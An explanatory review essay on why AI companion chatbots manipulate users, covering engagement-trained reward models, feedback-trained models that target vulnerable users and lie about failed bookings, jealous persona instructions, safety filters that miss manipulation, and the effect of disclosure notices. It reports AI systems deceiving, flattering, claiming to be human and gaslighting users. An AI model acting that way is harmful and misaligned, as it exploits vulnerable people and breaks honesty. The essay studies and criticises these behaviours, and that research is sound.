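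The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back. Users were more likely to return when the app avoided replies they would have rejected, which is mildly reassuring because it gives a company that wants loyal customers a reason not to annoy them. But retention was highest when the app used both signals, conversation length and likely rejection, and message counts don't show whether a user is enjoying a conversation or politely trying to end it.

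In De Freitas's experiment, people sent more messages after a manipulative farewell than after an ordinary one. Under Chai's simplest rule, a plea would count as engaging even if the user only answered "I said I'm going". Chai also tried a stricter rule that required two more messages. Of the five manipulative lines in De Freitas's experiment, only the curiosity hook averaged more than two messages. A reward model of this kind could therefore learn to favour curiosity hooks even if nobody at the company had thought of them.

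Irvine and colleagues didn't check whether the replies their system chose were manipulative. De Freitas's audit suggests that training for engagement doesn't necessarily lead to the worst behaviour, because Chai, the company known to have used it, had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes of the five commercial apps. Chai may have changed its method by then, and its competitors may train harder for engagement without publishing the details. Still, anyone who blames engagement training for these goodbyes has to explain Chai's lower rate.

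### Training on users' approval

Companies can also train on what users say they like, usually by collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some users approve of replies that harm them, so this method can still reward harmful replies, though it sounds safer than counting messages because the user is the judge.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns from such users. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, talk to simulated users. In most of the tests, a copy of the same model supplied the users' ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones.

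Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations that resembled therapy, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted encouragement. A travel assistant whose booking tool had failed learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, again without admitting the error.

In those first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then reran the therapy conversations with a mix of users, of whom only a small minority were susceptible. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from what they told it. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice.

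Training a chatbot to win users' approval makes it likely to target susceptible users. Suppose that 98 out of 100 users approve only of sensible advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. To please all 100, the chatbot has to tell the two groups apart and respond to them differently. In the main version of the experiment, the background text made the susceptible users easy to spot by describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the chatbot learned to target them even without that description.

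This is particularly worrying for companion apps. Dependent users are likely to reveal their dependence in conversation, and the app can store that information for months. An auditor who poses as an ordinary user may never see how the companion treats dependent users. De Freitas's audit, for example, relied on short, casual chats. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

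Attempts to prevent the behaviour were only partly successful. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce it in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. After this filtering, however, the travel assistant stopped lying about bookings but more often talked users out of them, which is harder to detect.

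No real person took part in these experiments, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected bad behaviour to earn good ratings. They describe one of these situations, advice about trying something risky, as unrealistic. Training on approval can teach a model to single out vulnerable people, but no one has shown that a companion company's model has learned to do this.

Later evidence from real users mainly concerns flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI later said the update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and others, which found that models trained on people's ratings can learn to mislead the raters about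 whether answers are correct.

A model's reasoning may not reveal the problem. When Williams and colleagues let their trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly 40 mainstream models for dark patterns and reported significant manipulation risks in the reasoning some of them display.

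Training on user approval could well explain constant validation, which users tend to like, but not jealousy and sexual pressure, which many users hate and would presumably rate badly. A model could learn jealousy from the minority who enjoy it, but if it had learned to target its behaviour as well as the simulated chatbot did, it should mostly avoid acting jealous with other users.

### Instructions and product features

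At least one companion's jealousy seems to come from its instructions. Ani is one of the animated companions that xAI added to Grok in 2025. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* reported that the company's instructions described her as "expressive" and "codependent". A profile on the website TechDevNotes says she can be "extremely jealous and possessive" and acts like a girlfriend in a "committed, codependent relationship".

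Grok's website later exposed the instructions for several personas, including Ani, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. The article quotes the instructions for the conspiracy theorist persona, which end with "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." A copy of Ani's instructions, posted online as *xAI Ani System Prompt*, gives her a small-town childhood, a dog named Dominus and a dislike of "small talk that goes nowhere".

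The public knows these instructions only through leaks, copies and press reports. But the accounts of Ani's personality agree, so xAI very probably asked for a dependent and possessive character. The accounts don't establish why. The company may have wanted to make it harder for users to leave, or it may have thought users would find a jealous girlfriend entertaining, as some people do.

Ani's product features also encourage continued use. According to Grok's response to Euronews (2025), she has an "affection system" in which a user's conversational choices affect whether she blushes or sends a heart. Chatbots are unreliable sources about their own products, but MediaPost also reported that she becomes sexually explicit after a certain level of engagement. Someone has to design and build a system that unlocks intimacy in stages, whereas a language model can write a flirtatious line without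 anyone planning it.

The same distinction is useful for other dark patterns. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights organisation, reviews existing lists of dark patterns, identifies 37 that could apply to chatbots, and sorts them into five groups. The table gives one example from each group and its most likely source.

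| Group | Example | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Meta's chatbot promises that a chat will stay between it and the user | Text from a model |
| Misleading information | Replika's opening screen offers "a companion that truly cares" | Text written by the company |
| Loss of autonomy for the sake of engagement | Replika rewards users for logging in every day | A product feature |
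| False social and emotional connection | A companion says what it liked about a film it "watched" | Text from a model, perhaps under instruction |
| Coercive monetisation | A chatbot puts pressure on a user to buy something | Either a model or the company |

Joshi and colleagues looked for examples of each pattern but didn't measure how common the patterns are. Some of their examples come from general assistants. When ChatGPT suggests a break after a long session, the button to "keep chatting" is large and black, while the option to stop is small text labelled "This was helpful". Someone at OpenAI must have approved that layout. ChatGPT has also ended replies with teasers such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is", which closely resemble the curiosity hook. The teasers could come from training, an instruction or both.

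The report accepts that a model can produce a dark pattern without anyone intending it. But Joshi and colleagues point out that platforms differ, which suggests that companies' design choices are often behind the behaviour. The audit of goodbyes supports this view, since one platform, Flourish, never responded manipulatively when users said goodbye.

*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) suggests why companies might make harmful choices. People turn to companion apps to relieve loneliness, but the apps earn more from users who remain dependent on them, a conflict the paper calls the "engagement–wellbeing paradox". Muldoon and Parke also describe "emotional upselling", in which an app deepens a user's attachment and then charges for the next stage. For example, one companion sent a voice message that the user had to pay to hear, with a note that sending it felt "a bit intimate".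 They add that Replika's owner aimed advertisements at lonely men and at people who had experienced childhood trauma.

Muldoon and Parke warned that advertising could make these incentives worse. Talkie and its Chinese counterpart already earn more from advertising than from subscriptions.

Muldoon and Parke's article explains the companies' motives well, but it relies on advertisements and earlier studies rather than on evidence from inside the companies. They cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about three US cents per hour of use through subscriptions. At that rate, the 82 seconds gained by the curiosity hook would be worth less than a tenth of a cent. Persuading someone to subscribe for another month is worth far more, so a company seeking revenue would care more about renewals than about delayed goodbyes.

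Designers may also copy what other apps do without thinking of it as manipulation. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) suggests that human-like cues are now so common in companion apps that designers may not recognise them as an ethical problem. A designer who gives a companion a sad face when the user leaves may think this is how companions should look.

### Imitation of romance and fiction

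Muldoon and Parke leave general-purpose models out of their argument because the companies that sell them have different financial incentives from companion chatbot companies. If the companion companies' incentives were the main cause of manipulative behaviour, a general-purpose model with no instruction to keep users talking should show much less of it.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four such models in their standard configuration: Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model replied to 368 single messages based on 31 themes from Reddit posts about AI companionship. In one message, the user says the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them. Another language model rated how far each reply encouraged companionship, for example by claiming feelings or inviting more conversation, and how far it set boundaries, for example by suggesting that the user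 talk to other people.

All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Gemma-3 did so most and Phi-4 least. Gemma told a user who felt understood that the message "means *so* much to me", although it also said it was an AI and didn't experience things as humans do. The models rarely presented themselves as better than human company. They explained their limits well when users said the chatbot was growing or learning, but less reliably when users seemed emotionally dependent on it.

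Most of these replies aren't manipulative, since even a friendly follow-up question can count as encouraging companionship. But the test shows that a model can talk like a companion without a companion persona. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that the behaviour emerges from instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, but they didn't compare the same models before and after that stage, which they would need to do to show this.

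They also used only one judge and one reply to each message. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) has since used three language models as judges to apply the same ratings to other conversations. At least two of the three gave the same rating in about 98.4% of cases.

In CompanionEval, an October 2026 test, a simulated user pushed ten models towards harmful behaviour. The test is closer to what happens in a companion app because the models play characters. Liao and colleagues created 100 settings for each of 13 kinds of harm, or 1,300 in all. Each setting has a user with a particular background, a companion suited to that user, and a situation in which the companion might misbehave. The tested model received only the conversation and the companion's name, description and personality, with no goal of keeping the user.

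Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and was instructed to provoke a specific harm. Another model judged whether the companion had gone along with the provocation. The researchers tested every setting in conversations of four lengths, from one turn to seven.

| Model | Unsafe after one turn | Unsafe after seven turns | Average over four lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
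| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.7% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 18.5% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.0% | 32.2% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 39.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 49.8% | 36.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.2% | 51.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 57.9% | 43.2% |
| All ten models | 9.8% | 28.1% | 20.7% |

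These figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often companions manipulate people in ordinary use. Real users don't usually try to make a companion misbehave, and the researchers chose Gemini 3.8 Flash to play the user partly because it provoked the most failures. The figures also cover all 13 harms, including hate speech and drug use, rather than manipulation alone.

The worst model failed more than 11 times as often as the best in the same settings. Nearly all large language models learn from fiction and online conversation, so imitation alone can't explain a gap this wide. Developers can evidently train much of the bad behaviour out of a model. Some of the worst performers are older or smaller models, which cost less to run and may therefore appeal to app makers who pay for every message.

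Liao and colleagues point out that even the five safest models did worse on harms specific to relationships. These models failed in 9.5% of dialogues about disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity, compared with 6.4% for the other nine harms. But infidelity accounts for almost all of that difference. The five models failed in an average of 18.6% of the infidelity dialogues, and without those dialogues the relationship figure falls to about 6.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest model overall, failed in 27% of the infidelity dialogues.

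The companion's infidelity fits imitation of romantic fiction, which often features it, better than it fits a goal of keeping customers. Developers have also had less reason to train against infidelity than against hate speech or advice on self-harm. However, the simulated user did push the chatbot towards it.

Imitation also explains cases such as the Character.AI persona that threatened suicide, which another user had based on a possessive character from a book. But a company can use imitation to increase engagement. Irvine and colleagues chose to train Chai's chatbot on novels because training on ordinary conversation had made it bland. Quarrels, secrets and declarations of love keep readers interested, and a model trained on novels will pick up some of those techniques.

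### Why safety filters miss it

A filter could in principle stop a manipulative reply before the user sees it, whatever caused the reply. Liao and colleagues tested three existing filter models, from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, and gave each one the list of 13 harms. None correctly identified any case of manipulation in the test set.

The team then trained a filter, CompanionGuard, on conversations from CompanionEval. For each failure, the training data included the companion's first unsafe reply and the safe reply just before it, if there was one. CompanionGuard had an F1 score of 46 on manipulation (F1 runs from 0 to 100, and missed cases and false alarms both lower it), while the best of three general language models scored 36. CompanionGuard detected control much better, with a score of 78, perhaps because orders are easier to recognise than hints.

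These scores may slightly overstate CompanionGuard's performance, because the same AI judge labelled both its training and test examples. GPT-5.6 Luna did marginally better than CompanionGuard on the simpler question of whether a reply was safe.

The failure of existing filters still matters. Developers designed them mainly to catch things like threats, slurs and instructions for self-harm, and "Please don't leave, I need you!" contains none of these. A company could run every reply through a respected safety filter and still put a lot of emotional pressure on its users. The manipulation would then reach users partly because nobody had checked for it.

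### How to tell the explanations apart

To separate the causes, researchers need to change one and keep the others the same. Most existing studies examine finished products or models, in which all four causes may be present. Even the models in CompanionEval and INTIMA, which had no retention goal, had been through training that probably rewarded replies people liked.

| Explanation | A test that would isolate it | Who could run it |
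|---|---|---|
| Training for engagement | Compare the replies an app showed with the ones it discarded | The company |
| Training on approval | Compare a model before and after this training, with both dependent and independent users | The company, or anyone with both versions of an open model |
| Instructions | Remove the request for jealousy and change nothing else | The company, or outsiders with a copy of the instructions and a different model |
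| Imitation | Give the persona to a model trained only to predict text | Anyone with a suitable open model |

Outsiders could test whether engagement training favours manipulative farewells, starting with Chai. Irvine and colleagues released their models, so researchers could score De Freitas's farewell lines with a 2023 reward model and see whether the manipulative ones score higher. This test would be direct and easy to run, though it wouldn't show what Chai or anyone else uses now.

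Different explanations fit different behaviours. xAI's instructions best explain Ani's jealousy. Daily rewards and message limits are product decisions, even if nobody planned the quarrels that used up one participant's free messages. Flattery probably comes mostly from training on approval. Manipulative replies to goodbyes are harder to explain, because people say "You're leaving already?" to each other and a model could easily have learned it from them. But such replies were more than four times as common on PolyBuzz as on Chai, which suggests something the companies control makes a large difference.

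Testing the underlying model isn't enough to find out where an app's manipulative behaviour comes from. MiniMax-M3 did better than average in CompanionEval, yet 57% of replies to users' goodbyes on Talkie, which MiniMax owns, were manipulative. The two tests measured different things more than a year apart, and Talkie may not use that model. An app's persona instructions and its method of choosing replies can also lead to manipulative replies from a model that otherwise behaves well.

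Companies hold most of the missing evidence. They know what instructions they currently give their models, what they reward in training and which replies they discard. They also have the results of their own experiments on users, which would show whether they noticed manipulation and what they did about it. A company that trains only for longer conversations may not intend its companions to plead with people, but it can no longer call the pleading an accident if it finds it in tests and keeps the model because more users renew their subscriptions.

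## What are users told about a companion's purpose, and does telling them help?

Most companion users know they are talking to a machine, but companies tell them much less about what it is meant to achieve. In the most relevant experiment so far, a prominent AI label made no difference to how much a chatbot changed people's opinions, but telling people that it had instructions to persuade them roughly halved the effect. That chatbot argued about public policy, though, and no published study appears to have tested a similar notice on a companion.

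### Four things a company can disclose

A company can tell users that a companion is a machine, what it can and can't do or feel, what the company wants it to achieve and who profits, and when the company has changed it. The table shows how each disclosure might read for Iris, Sam's invented companion, if her company sold advertising.

| What the company discloses | Example notice | Where users might find it now |
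|---|---|---|
| That the companion is a machine | "Iris is an AI, not a person." | Sign-up pages and chat screens |
| What it can and can't do or feel | "Iris may lose old conversations. When she says she misses you, that is part of her role." | Help pages, or a general warning about mistakes |
| What the company wants, and who profits | "We designed Iris to keep you chatting, and we earn money from advertisements while you do." | Privacy policies, investor documents, leaked prompts |
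| When the company has changed it | "We replaced Iris's language model last night." | Blog posts, or nowhere |

Most of the notices that companies display or legislators ask for cover only the fact that the chatbot is an AI. California requires a periodic notice that a companion chatbot is "artificially generated and not human", according to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025). The line about accepting terms on ChatGPT's home screen identifies it as an AI chatbot, according to a caption from the Milwaukee radio station WUWM (2026). Legislators in US states have proposed hundreds of chatbot safety bills in two years, and Karpas reports that most focus on transparency or mandatory disclosure rather than manipulative design.

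General assistants often carry a notice that they can make mistakes. A blog post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute raises the question of whether this is enough to protect people from treating a chatbot as human. It probably isn't, because the notice covers wrong facts and not feelings. Sam could accept that Iris is an AI that makes mistakes and still believe that she is lonely when he logs off. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which one in five US adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient.

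### What Replika's users could read, and where

The company behind Replika discloses several facts, but in different places. Mozilla's *Replika* (2024), a privacy review from the foundation behind the Firefox browser, collected much of the company's wording as it stood in February 2024. The table adds wording that other researchers recorded in different years, so perhaps no single user saw all of it.

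| Where | What users could read |
|---|---|
| App-store description | Replika "genuinely cares about you" |
| Opening screen | "a companion that truly cares" |
| Explanation of the technology | "100% artificial intelligence", combining a language model with scripted lines |
| Privacy policy | The company shares data about users' behaviour with advertisers, but not their conversations |
| A chat | "I don't feel like an AI anymore" |

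The company also called Replika a "compassionate and empathetic AI friend". This description makes clear that Replika is an AI, but the word "compassionate" is misleading. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a concern that such adjectives may lead people to overestimate the support a chatbot can give. The company was more candid on its blog, where it warned that the companion might occasionally agree if someone typed "I'm not good enough".

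The privacy policy came closest to explaining who profited. It said the company gave advertising firms details such as which links people clicked. Mozilla counted 210 trackers within five minutes of use. The company also promised in the policy not to use conversations for marketing, but Mozilla questioned how this fitted with another clause, which seemed to let the company use chats for "developing" its business and marketing strategies.

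Someone who read all of this would have learned that Replika was software and that their behaviour helped to sell advertising. They wouldn't have learned whether the company had instructed the companion to keep them talking or to steer them towards a subscription.

In January 2025, the advocacy groups Young People's Alliance, Encode and Tech Justice Law Project complained about Replika to the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. They alleged that the company used deceptive marketing to reach vulnerable people and encouraged them to depend emotionally on the companion. A clearer AI label wouldn't address these allegations, because they concern what the product does for people and what the company wants from its users.

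### When the character contradicts the notice

A chatbot can contradict what users have been told about it. Yun and colleagues had 22 adults chat with a companion called Day, usually over several weeks. The consent form told participants that they would be talking to an AI that mimicked human behaviour, but Day's system prompt instructed it to present itself as human.

Day told one participant, a historian, that it had just eaten some leftover pizza. When she asked how an AI could eat pizza, it replied, "I'm not AI, I'm just Day", asked whether she was feeling okay and added, "did the lazy day mess with your head". The reply suggested that something was wrong with her, though she was right that Day was an AI.

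This is closer to gaslighting than most of the replies that users complain about, and its cause is better documented. The researchers had told the model to pass as human, but they hadn't told it to question anyone's state of mind. The model seems to have added that because staying in character required some reason to reject what the historian had said, and she had just mentioned a lazy day. She doesn't appear to have believed it, since she later asked whether Day went offline when a user was inactive.

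Five of the 22 participants objected to the pretence when Day described physical activities. One said that its claim to have had lunch made the conversation less immersive, and that she would have preferred "I can't eat lunch, I'm not human".

A false claim to be human can also be dangerous. In August 2025, Reuters reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. He chatted on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a persona created by Meta. It repeatedly told him it was real and invited him to an address in New York. He fell on his way there and died of his injuries. The chat included a warning that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen.

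*The Siren Song of LLMs* coded 482 incidents from two public databases of AI failures, including some in which chatbots posed as licensed therapists, tax advisers or government officials and then gave specific guidance. A false credential is harmful even when users know it comes from a machine, because they may assume somebody has checked the advice. The Character.AI persona that promised to keep a therapy conversation private could mislead users in a similar way, since no therapist was bound by that promise.

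Character.AI's chats have carried a notice telling users to treat everything a character says as fiction, which would include a character's insistence that it is real. In practice, the notice may not settle the matter, because it is the same for everyone and easy to stop noticing. Unlike a character in a novel, a chatbot character can answer when a user asks whether it exists, and the user may have trusted it for months.

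The notice is also too broad to be much use. In one conversation, a character might make up a childhood, recommend a breathing exercise and urge the user to see a doctor. If all of this is labelled fiction, the user has to work out which parts to act on.

A company could avoid much of this by having the character answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks what it is. It can be hard to tell when a question is sincere, since a user in the middle of a detective story may ask "Are you human?" and want the android suspect to lie. Stepping out of the role for one line would spoil that scene slightly, but that seems less harmful than deceiving someone like Wongbandue.

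### What an AI label changes

Labels help most when they give people new information. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two chatbots that followed the same script, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. Participants revealed more about themselves to "Sam". The Debrief's *AI outperformed humans at emotional connections* describes another experiment, in which an AI was better than people at creating closeness in deep conversations when participants didn't know it was an AI. Its advantage shrank when the researchers labelled it as AI.

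These results suggest that a label can reduce intimacy between strangers when one of them is an AI that would otherwise pass for human. They are weaker evidence about companion apps, whose users mostly chose to talk to an AI.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides the best test of a label on people who can already tell a chatbot's purpose. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policy proposals with a chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence, without revealing that it was trying to. All participants were told that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation.

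One group saw no label. A second group had to spend at least ten seconds on a page explaining that the chatbot was an AI, and then saw a banner repeating this throughout the chat. A third group saw the AI label and the warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." For this group, the page also stated which position the chatbot would argue for, quoted part of its instructions and said it had been instructed to hide its goal.

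| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label had almost no effect, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. It also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. In the labelled group, 97.8% remembered the label. Nearly everyone in the unlabelled group had also realised they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label.

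### Do repeated reminders help or hurt?

Linnea Laestadius, who led the early research on Replika users, is now one of the main critics of mandatory reminders. She and Celeste Campos-Castillo set out their objections in a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises.

They argue first that reminders rest on a mistaken idea of why people become attached. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know they are talking to a chatbot and become attached anyway. Knowing this may even strengthen the attachment, since people confide in a chatbot partly because they believe it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them.

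Some of Day's users support this. Four of the 22 said they found it easier to open up because it was an AI, and one said she told it things about her relationship that she kept from her friends. The experiment with "Sam" seems to contradict this, since people revealed more to a supposed human. But a research assistant they would never meet again is also fairly safe to confide in, whereas the alternative for many companion users is a friend or relative who might think less of them.

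The second objection is that reminders could cause distress. Some people who get comfort from a chatbot are already sad that it isn't human. Laestadius says that reminding an isolated person of this "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". Campos-Castillo warns that, in the most extreme case, telling someone that a companion doesn't exist in this reality could encourage thoughts of leaving this reality to join it. She points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot.

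That is a reason for great care, but one message can't show that a reminder would have made things worse or that its absence helped. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't want to abolish reminders. They think the risk depends on the conversation, and that a reminder during a casual chat is probably less harmful than one that interrupts somebody in despair. They want researchers to find out when to send or pause reminders and, as Michigan State University (2026) reports, how to phrase them.

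Michal Luria, who studies people's relationships with computers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Karpas that almost all users know they are talking to an AI, but "that doesn't change how our brain works in response". People looked after Tamagotchis, the egg-shaped electronic pets of the 1990s, without believing they were alive.

The best argument for reminders is that a few users don't know they are talking to an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 1% to 2% of participants failed to say afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Some of them probably just answered carelessly. But if even 1% of Character.AI's roughly 12 million monthly users were mistaken, that would be 120,000 people. A reminder takes almost no effort to provide, and one that stayed on the screen might have mattered a great deal for someone like Wongbandue. In the experiment, though, the share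 who failed to say so was about the same with or without the label, so a label may not reach the people who most need it.

People can also stop believing something they once knew. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of mental health harm that people had sent to a support group. Clinicians found signs of delusional beliefs in 102 of them. The most common theme, found in 47 of those 102, was the belief that an AI was conscious.

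The reports are unverified and come from people who wanted to report harm, so they can't show how common such beliefs are. The form for friends and relatives also asked whether the person had called the AI "conscious, alive, or a real person", so the subject probably came up more often than it would have otherwise. Still, the reports describe people with serious problems whom a survey of ordinary users would mostly miss.

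The usual reminder that a chatbot isn't human wouldn't contradict what most of these people seem to have believed, because someone who thinks an AI has become conscious already agrees that it isn't human. A notice about what the chatbot can do and why it talks about its feelings would be more relevant, though a person with a fixed delusion might explain that away too. Users who believed that OpenAI's safety system had trapped their real companion could read a reminder as the company silencing it.

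No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned companion users to get repeated reminders or none. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are probably right that reminders will do little to prevent attachment in people who chose an AI companion. Their warning that reminders could cause serious harm is plausible but untested. On present evidence, a permanently visible label and a truthful answer to a direct question seem safer than a message that interrupts every few hours regardless of what the user has just said.

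### Can users spot manipulation for themselves?

Notices about a companion's purpose would matter less if users could already recognise manipulation in its replies. *The Siren Song of LLMs* tested this ability in 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each participant read 11 short scenarios, with one manipulative and one neutral reply to each. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, without revealing that one was meant to be.

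| Behaviour in the scenario | Participants who noticed it, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Sexual or emotional intimacy | 31 |
| Promoting particular brands | 31 |
| Posing as a licensed professional | 29 |
| Padding a reply to prolong the conversation | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 |
| Using training material without revealing the source | 15 |

The paper reports that participants recognised 82.9% of the manipulative replies overall, or about nine out of 11 each, but also that they recognised an average of 7.5 (68%). The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer had explained what to look for. The lower figure fits the counts in the table better.

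The rate in everyday use is probably lower than even 68%. Participants saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one, and the interviewer asked them about manipulation 11 times. Almost anyone would also object to the intimacy scenario, in which a chatbot playing a Disney princess became sexually explicit with a 14-year-old. That scenario provides little evidence about whether an adult would notice a companion becoming needier over several months.

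Participants were worst at noticing manipulation that resembles ordinary friendliness. In one scenario, a user has stopped taking their medication and the chatbot congratulates them. One participant found the reply "heart-warming" but felt deceived after comparing it with the more responsible one. Companion chatbots depend heavily on warmth and praise, so their users may be especially likely to miss this kind of manipulation.

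Participants still preferred a reply they had identified as manipulative to the neutral one 18.4% of the time, and 32% of the time when the manipulation was excessive flattery.

Participants disagreed about whom to blame, and their answers depended on what the chatbot did. When it posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. When it invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 blamed the company. Six blamed the user for being taken in by flattery.

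One participant thought the model and the company were both responsible, but added that "the disclaimer puts the company in a grey area". Any notice could benefit the company more than its users if it does little to protect them but makes them less likely to hold the company responsible.

### What happens when people learn the chatbot's goal

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the warning about the chatbot's goal had the opposite effect. People who read it thought the campaign's methods were less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. They also argued with the chatbot more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They weren't noticeably angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group (3.4 compared with 3.0).

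The AI label did not hurt the campaign, but the full warning cut its influence by about half and somewhat damaged its reputation. This may explain why companies readily tell users that a chatbot is an AI but rarely tell them what it is for.

The experiment has some limits even as a study of political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the chatbot's goal, its method and its order to conceal the goal together. The order to conceal may account for much of the effect, because people tend to distrust anyone they know is hiding something. Participants who had just read that a chatbot was trying to change their minds may also have been reluctant to admit that it had. And they saw the warning only once, whereas someone who opens an app every day might soon ignore it.

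Day's users learned about its goals only in a final interview, when Yun and colleagues showed them the psychological profile the software had written about them, the memories it had saved and its aims for future conversations. One aim was to understand the roots of a participant's guilt. Day had also used two hidden strategies, pursuing a subject in depth or changing it often, and most participants had experienced both.

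Half of the 22 people interviewed had already suspected that Day "had its own agenda". The interview changed how all of them saw their conversations, but in different ways. One concluded that "Day was the mastermind of our conversation". Another thought that how Day worked mattered no more than the inside of a vacuum cleaner. A third liked that Day had goals but would rather not have known, because he would have spent every chat "looking for, like, hooks".

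Most participants still thought that Day had adapted to them in a meaningful way, and they kept describing what it "wanted". Twelve said they would like to set their own limits, such as telling it not to dig so deep on days when they were tired. Users can only ask for such a setting once they know that the chatbot has a strategy. However, Day's goals had nothing to do with keeping customers, and the study had no comparison group. The study shows the range of reactions better than how common each would be.

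Yun and colleagues recommend letting users look up a chatbot's current strategy and memories, instead of showing everything to everyone. This would suit the man who preferred not to know. But the people who most need the information may never look for it, so this option would work better alongside a short, visible notice than in place of one.

### Would it help to disclose that a companion is meant to keep users talking?

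Such a notice would probably help less on a companion app. A warning about persuasion works partly because people can argue back, and guilt and affection are harder to argue with. Participant 12 suspected a commercial motive behind her companion's messages but still worried about the companion. Many users also assume that any free app is designed to take up their time, and earlier advertising research cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosure adds little when the motive is already obvious.

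On the other hand, the curiosity hook seems to work partly because people take it at face value. A user who has read that Iris has instructions to delay goodbyes may recognize "one more thing" as a way to keep them talking. De Freitas told Karpas that consumers might eventually leave an app if they detected the manipulation.

The notice would also have to be true without being misleading. xAI could have quoted the instructions that made Ani codependent. But a company that used reward models like Chai's could truthfully say it had never told its companions to delay people. To be useful, the notice would have to cover what the company rewards in training and how it chooses between replies, and outsiders would have to be able to check it.

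Researchers could quickly run a first test by adding notices to De Freitas and colleagues' experiment with their chatbot, Jessie. Everyone would talk to the same companion, which would actually be instructed to prolong conversations. Before the chat, each person would see one of four notices of similar length.

| Group | Notice |
|---|---|
| 1 | How to change the text size |
| 2 | The companion is an AI, not a person |
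| 3 | The companion is an AI, and its messages about missing you are part of its role |
| 4 | The companion is an AI with instructions to keep you talking, and its maker earns money when you stay |

When participants said goodbye, Jessie would reply with either the curiosity hook or "I exist solely for you, remember?" If a purpose notice worked as well as it did against political persuasion, the extra time from the hook would fall from 82 seconds to about 41. The notice's effect on persuasion was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of that size between two groups would take roughly 250 people in each, and detecting one half as large would take about 1,000 in each.

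A longer trial would then need to recruit people who already had a companion, since people who have just met Jessie have little reason to feel guilty about leaving her. Over three months, some would see the notice once and others every day, which would show whether its effect wears off. The researchers should measure spending, sleep and time with friends as well as minutes in the app. They should also check regularly for distress and have clinical support ready. Laestadius's warning about isolated users could apply to this notice too, and being told that a companion has instructions to keep them from leaving may hurt users more than another reminder that it is a machine.

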